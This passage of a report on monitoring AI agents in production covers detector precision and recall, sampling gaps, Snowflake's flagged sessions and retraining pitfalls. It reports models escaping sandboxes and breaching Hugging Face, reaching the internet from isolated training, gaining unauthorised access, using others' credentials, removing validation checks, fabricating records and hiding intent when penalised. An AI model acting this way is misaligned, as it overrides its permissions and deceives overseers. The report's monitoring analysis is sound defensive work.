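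At layer 2, one type of investigator looks for incidents that need a response, such as an agent leaving its sandbox. Another looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. Layer 3 compares the agent's own record with evidence from outside it, as an earlier section recommended for gaps in agent logs.

False alarms still limit how OpenAI responds to alerts from the last layer. According to Diario TI, they prevent the company from paging staff around the clock for every workload, so it does this only for training of the most advanced models. Where paging is on, high-priority alerts usually reach security and training staff within 15 minutes. Elsewhere, an accurate alert might wait until morning. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes, so a false alarm at night would delay a job instead of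 waking someone.

### One replayed incident and one live one

The July attack on Hugging Face began in a part of OpenAI's operations where this kind of monitoring was off. OpenAI says the models escaped their isolated environment during internal cybersecurity evaluations run with reduced safeguards. To test the new system, the company replayed the recorded behaviour through its current monitors. In the replay, they raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems.

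Thirty hours would give a person ample time to respond, but the replay is weak evidence about new incidents. OpenAI expanded the system in response to this incident, so its engineers knew what to detect. The replay is therefore close to testing a classifier on its training data. Even if the incident had been new to the monitors, catching one case out of one rules out only a recall below 5%, as the first row of the earlier table shows. No one outside OpenAI has published a validation of the replay.

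It also does not show how often the same monitors would raise false alarms in harmless evaluations. Much of what agents are permitted to do in a cybersecurity test will look suspicious, because they are supposed to search for vulnerabilities.

An early alarm also does not guarantee a response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. On-call staff traced the activity to the agents and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. An internal team had seen related warning signs a month earlier. The June alarm came weeks before the breach, and the failure was in how people judged it.

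A live case from September is better evidence, because nobody could have prepared the monitors for it. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it improved containment.

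This is one incident, and OpenAI chose to publicise it. An escape that the monitors missed would not appear in the report unless someone found it another way. The incident also happened in training, where paging works at all hours. The alarm came after the escape, so it could give early warning only of what the model might have done next.

In November OpenAI announced *Control Room*, a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job has an ID, which the software running the model checks before producing more output. Once a monitor or a person ends the job, the software rejects further requests from it. If Control Room fails, the software rejects all requests.

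Noticing and deciding therefore take longer than stopping the agent. In the September case, up to 18 minutes passed before a person started reading. An agent that takes one step every ten seconds would complete 108 steps in that time, and three or four more in the 35 seconds needed to stop it.

A more convincing test would keep the monitors' settings unchanged, wait for new incidents to be discovered by any means, and publish how many the monitors had flagged and missed. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but Diario TI notes that the October report gives no detection rates.

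### What 610 flagged sessions contained

Snowflake, a cloud data company, has published a review of 610 sessions that a detector flagged in the company's internal data. For each session, the reviewers checked the original request, the agent's actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcome.

| Verdict | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
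| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was between 3.4% and 8.0%, depending on how the 28 unresolved sessions turn out. Reviewers read about 29 sessions for every confirmed case. Quite a good detector could have precision this low if concerning sessions are rare. For example, if one session in 10,000 were concerning and the detector caught 80% of those, a precision of 3.4% would mean a false positive rate of about 0.2%. Snowflake reviewed only flagged sessions, so the detector's recall and the base rate are unknown.

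Most of the harmless sessions were security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks, analysis of system records or code optimisation. These tasks involve the same actions as a breach. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to confirm that a junior employee's account can't open the payroll tables. To test this, the agent would request each table, be refused, and try other routes. Its log would look a lot like steps 3 to 7 of the invented portal log, and only the engineer's request and authority to make it would show that nothing was wrong.

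Snowflake found that neither the type of action nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for this context, so raising the threshold would not have removed many of the false alarms. The company now plans to tell the detector who owns a resource, what the user authorised, how far the request extends and what effect the action had, before it escalates a case. This information is the written boundary that Arora found missing in many organisations.

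The 21 confirmed sessions are not a count of concerning behaviour as this report defines it, because Snowflake built the detector to find people who misuse agents for cyberattacks. In some of the confirmed sessions, though, the agent went beyond the apparent scope of a request. The 21 also include blocked attempts. Snowflake warns that the results are not "production accuracy", because the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard.

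When an input is missing or the detector returns an empty or malformed answer, the system records a failure and keeps the session in a queue. This would be worth copying, since a simpler pipeline might count such a session as harmless because it raised no alarm.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has published less data comparable to these numbers. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) summarises the company's August 2026 risk report, which describes an automated system that reviews transcripts of internal use after the fact, using weaker models than the ones it monitors. Anthropic says this monitoring covers most high-risk internal use, but gives no percentages.

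Some traffic is reviewed only by sampling, at a rate of 0.2%. This traffic included the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Sampling at this rate can measure common problems, but it is almost useless for catching a rare incident. A single concerning run has a one in 500 chance of review, and a type of misbehaviour would have to occur about 1,500 times before the sample had a 95% chance of including an example.

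Using weaker models as monitors may also lower recall. In OpenAI's tests, monitors based on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more cases than monitors based on two sibling models, Terra and Luna. Part of that advantage came from a monitoring prompt optimised for Sol, so the effect of capability alone is unclear. METR also found gaps in Anthropic's monitoring, and concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of the safeguards.

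There appear to be no comparable counts of alarms or confirmed cases for Google DeepMind's internal agents. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes activation probes from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but these are meant to catch misuse. Anthropic's probes monitor the user's message and the model's reply for risks such as biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind's monitor only the input, for requests to help with cyberattacks. Neither would help much with an agent that exceeds its authority after an innocent request, as the agent in the Medicare case did.

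### What outside researchers can learn from real records

People outside these companies have to work with whatever records become public. Of the 44 incidents in METR's collection, 18 come from METR's own capability tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI post. This split probably reflects how much each company discloses more than how its agents behave.

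METR grades each incident by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop it. None of the agents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from their logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if companies had applied it. The sample is biased towards this conclusion, because someone had to find each incident in a record, and an agent that had erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear. METR also can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

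Researchers can also use records of ordinary work to study whether an agent's past errors predict later ones. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, using AgentLogs, an archive of coding-agent sessions on GitHub. They labelled two types of error in 163 sessions from five software projects. In one session, an agent tried to read a script at the wrong path, although an earlier search had shown the correct one. Later it reported that a setup step was missing, although the code it had inspected included that step.

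They used a Hawkes model, in which every error temporarily raises the rate of further errors. In a simple version with one type of error, the rate at time t is

rate(t) = μ + sum over past errors of α × e^(−β × time since the error).

Here μ is the baseline rate, α is the increase caused by one error, and β controls how quickly the increase fades. If μ is 0.01 errors per minute, α is 0.04, and the increase halves every ten minutes, then the rate is 0.05 per minute immediately after an error, 0.03 after ten minutes, and 0.02 after twenty. A second error at the ten-minute mark would raise the rate from 0.03 to 0.07.

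The researchers fitted this model and one without memory of past errors, then compared them on 78 held-out sessions that contained 52 errors. The model with memory predicted the timing of the errors better, by 10.0 units of log likelihood (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), or about 21% higher likelihood per error on average. Past errors therefore predicted later ones, but only modestly. There was also a gain in a second analysis, on 950 runs from a benchmark of tasks with competing goals and constraints.

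An agent may make several errors in the same session because earlier errors cause later ones, for example when it relies on a false claim that it made earlier. Or the task may simply be harder, leading to several errors without any of them causing the others. An early error justifies a higher detector score in either case, but the difference matters a lot to an operator who hopes to prevent later errors by correcting the first.

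These errors are mostly incompetence, so the result may not extend to breaches of authority. The researchers call the analysis exploratory. The labels are provisional, and the interval does not account for the other versions of the model the researchers tried before settling on this test. They also assume that a supervisor learns of each error promptly, because a memory that fades within minutes is of little use if reports arrive an hour late.

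### Retraining on reviewed alarms

Every reviewed alarm gives the operator a labelled example. Snowflake's reviewers have to give a reason for each verdict and can't overwrite earlier verdicts, which makes it easier to correct labels later. The 561 authorised sessions are hard negatives from real work and are probably more useful than invented ones. The 21 confirmed sessions are too few to train a good detector, but they can serve as a permanent test that each new version has to pass. Snowflake plans to turn its high-confidence findings into fixed test cases.

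A detector retrained only on its own alarms will keep missing the kinds of cases it already misses (see the section on partial review), so its training data should also include cases from a random sample, such as OpenAI's 5%. This is harder to arrange for customers' traffic. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's monitoring of selected external deployments does not routinely send flagged cases to the company's own reviewers, partly for privacy reasons. The monitoring system can pause a conversation and give the user information to review, or alert a business customer's security team. The people who learn whether an alarm was correct may then be outside OpenAI, and the training data for the next detector would come mostly from internal traffic.

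Using a detector's alarms to train the agent can make its misbehaviour harder to detect. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI found that penalising a model for the bad intentions in its written reasoning did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the model to hide its intent. A model can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by revealing less, and training reinforces both. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a training run triggers a misalignment monitor, and keeps the run in the training data. This means the model may be rewarded for misbehaving.

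### When the agents change

A detector's training data goes out of date as operators adopt new models and tools. Probes are especially affected because their weights apply to the activations of one model, so a probe that reads the agent's own activations has to be refitted for each new model. A new tool can suddenly make an unfamiliar action routine. Fixing a problem with the agent can also make the data outdated. After OpenAI rewrote the instructions that had encouraged its coding agent to get round refusals, older alerts no longer represented the agent's usual behaviour.

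New models can also provide less evidence. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports that the model's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The layer 1 reviewer relies partly on that reasoning, so it may have lower recall on Astra's logs than on an earlier model's. In the reward-hacking experiment described earlier, removing all the agent's commentary roughly halved GPT-5.4's recall. The loss is probably smaller for Astra because its reasoning is still available. The system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes the model's underlying alignment as the main protection in large external deployments and monitoring as an additional one.

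Changes in the alarm rate are difficult to interpret. Suppose alarms rise from five to ten per 100,000 runs in the month that an operator introduces a new model and updates the detector. The new model may misbehave more, the new detector may be more sensitive, or people may be giving the agent riskier tasks. The operator could isolate the detector's effect by running the old and new detectors on the same logs, and the model's effect by running the old and new models on the same tasks.

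OpenAI does something like the second comparison. It takes a fixed set of production conversations with identifying details removed and has different models continue each one from the same point. For agents, another language model simulates the tools' replies, using recorded calls and a copy of the files. Inconsistencies in the simulated replies could lead a model to identify the situation as a test and behave differently.

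### What production monitoring cannot show

In a December 2026 post, OpenAI describes the limits of monitoring its own agents. The results depend on which tasks the agents receive and which failures the monitors can detect. Safeguards that block actions hide what a model would have done without them, as with the approval gates discussed earlier. Internal use reflects how OpenAI's researchers work, so the findings may not apply elsewhere. A hospital's agents, for instance, have different tools, different permissions and users who are less interested in testing them.

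Misbehaviour rates measured outside production can be too low or too high. OpenAI expected models to behave better when they knew they were being tested. In one study, however, models that often reasoned about what they were supposed to do in a test respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in production, so such tests may be more reliable for ranking models than for estimating how often they misbehave.

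Users' reactions can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, uses reasoning models to search real conversations for user responses that suggest something went wrong, and then to diagnose the problem. This method doesn't require a list of known misbehaviours, but it does require a user who notices the problem. The user in the portal example had little reason to suspect one, because they received exactly the table they had asked for.

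OpenAI uses auditor agents to look for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. The auditors alter tasks and environments to provoke misbehaviour, and adapt each attempt to the result of the last. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Because the auditors try to cause failures, their results show what a model can do but not how often it does it. OpenAI could also measure its monitors' recall directly on the unsafe runs the auditors produce, though that recall might not hold for unprovoked breaches.
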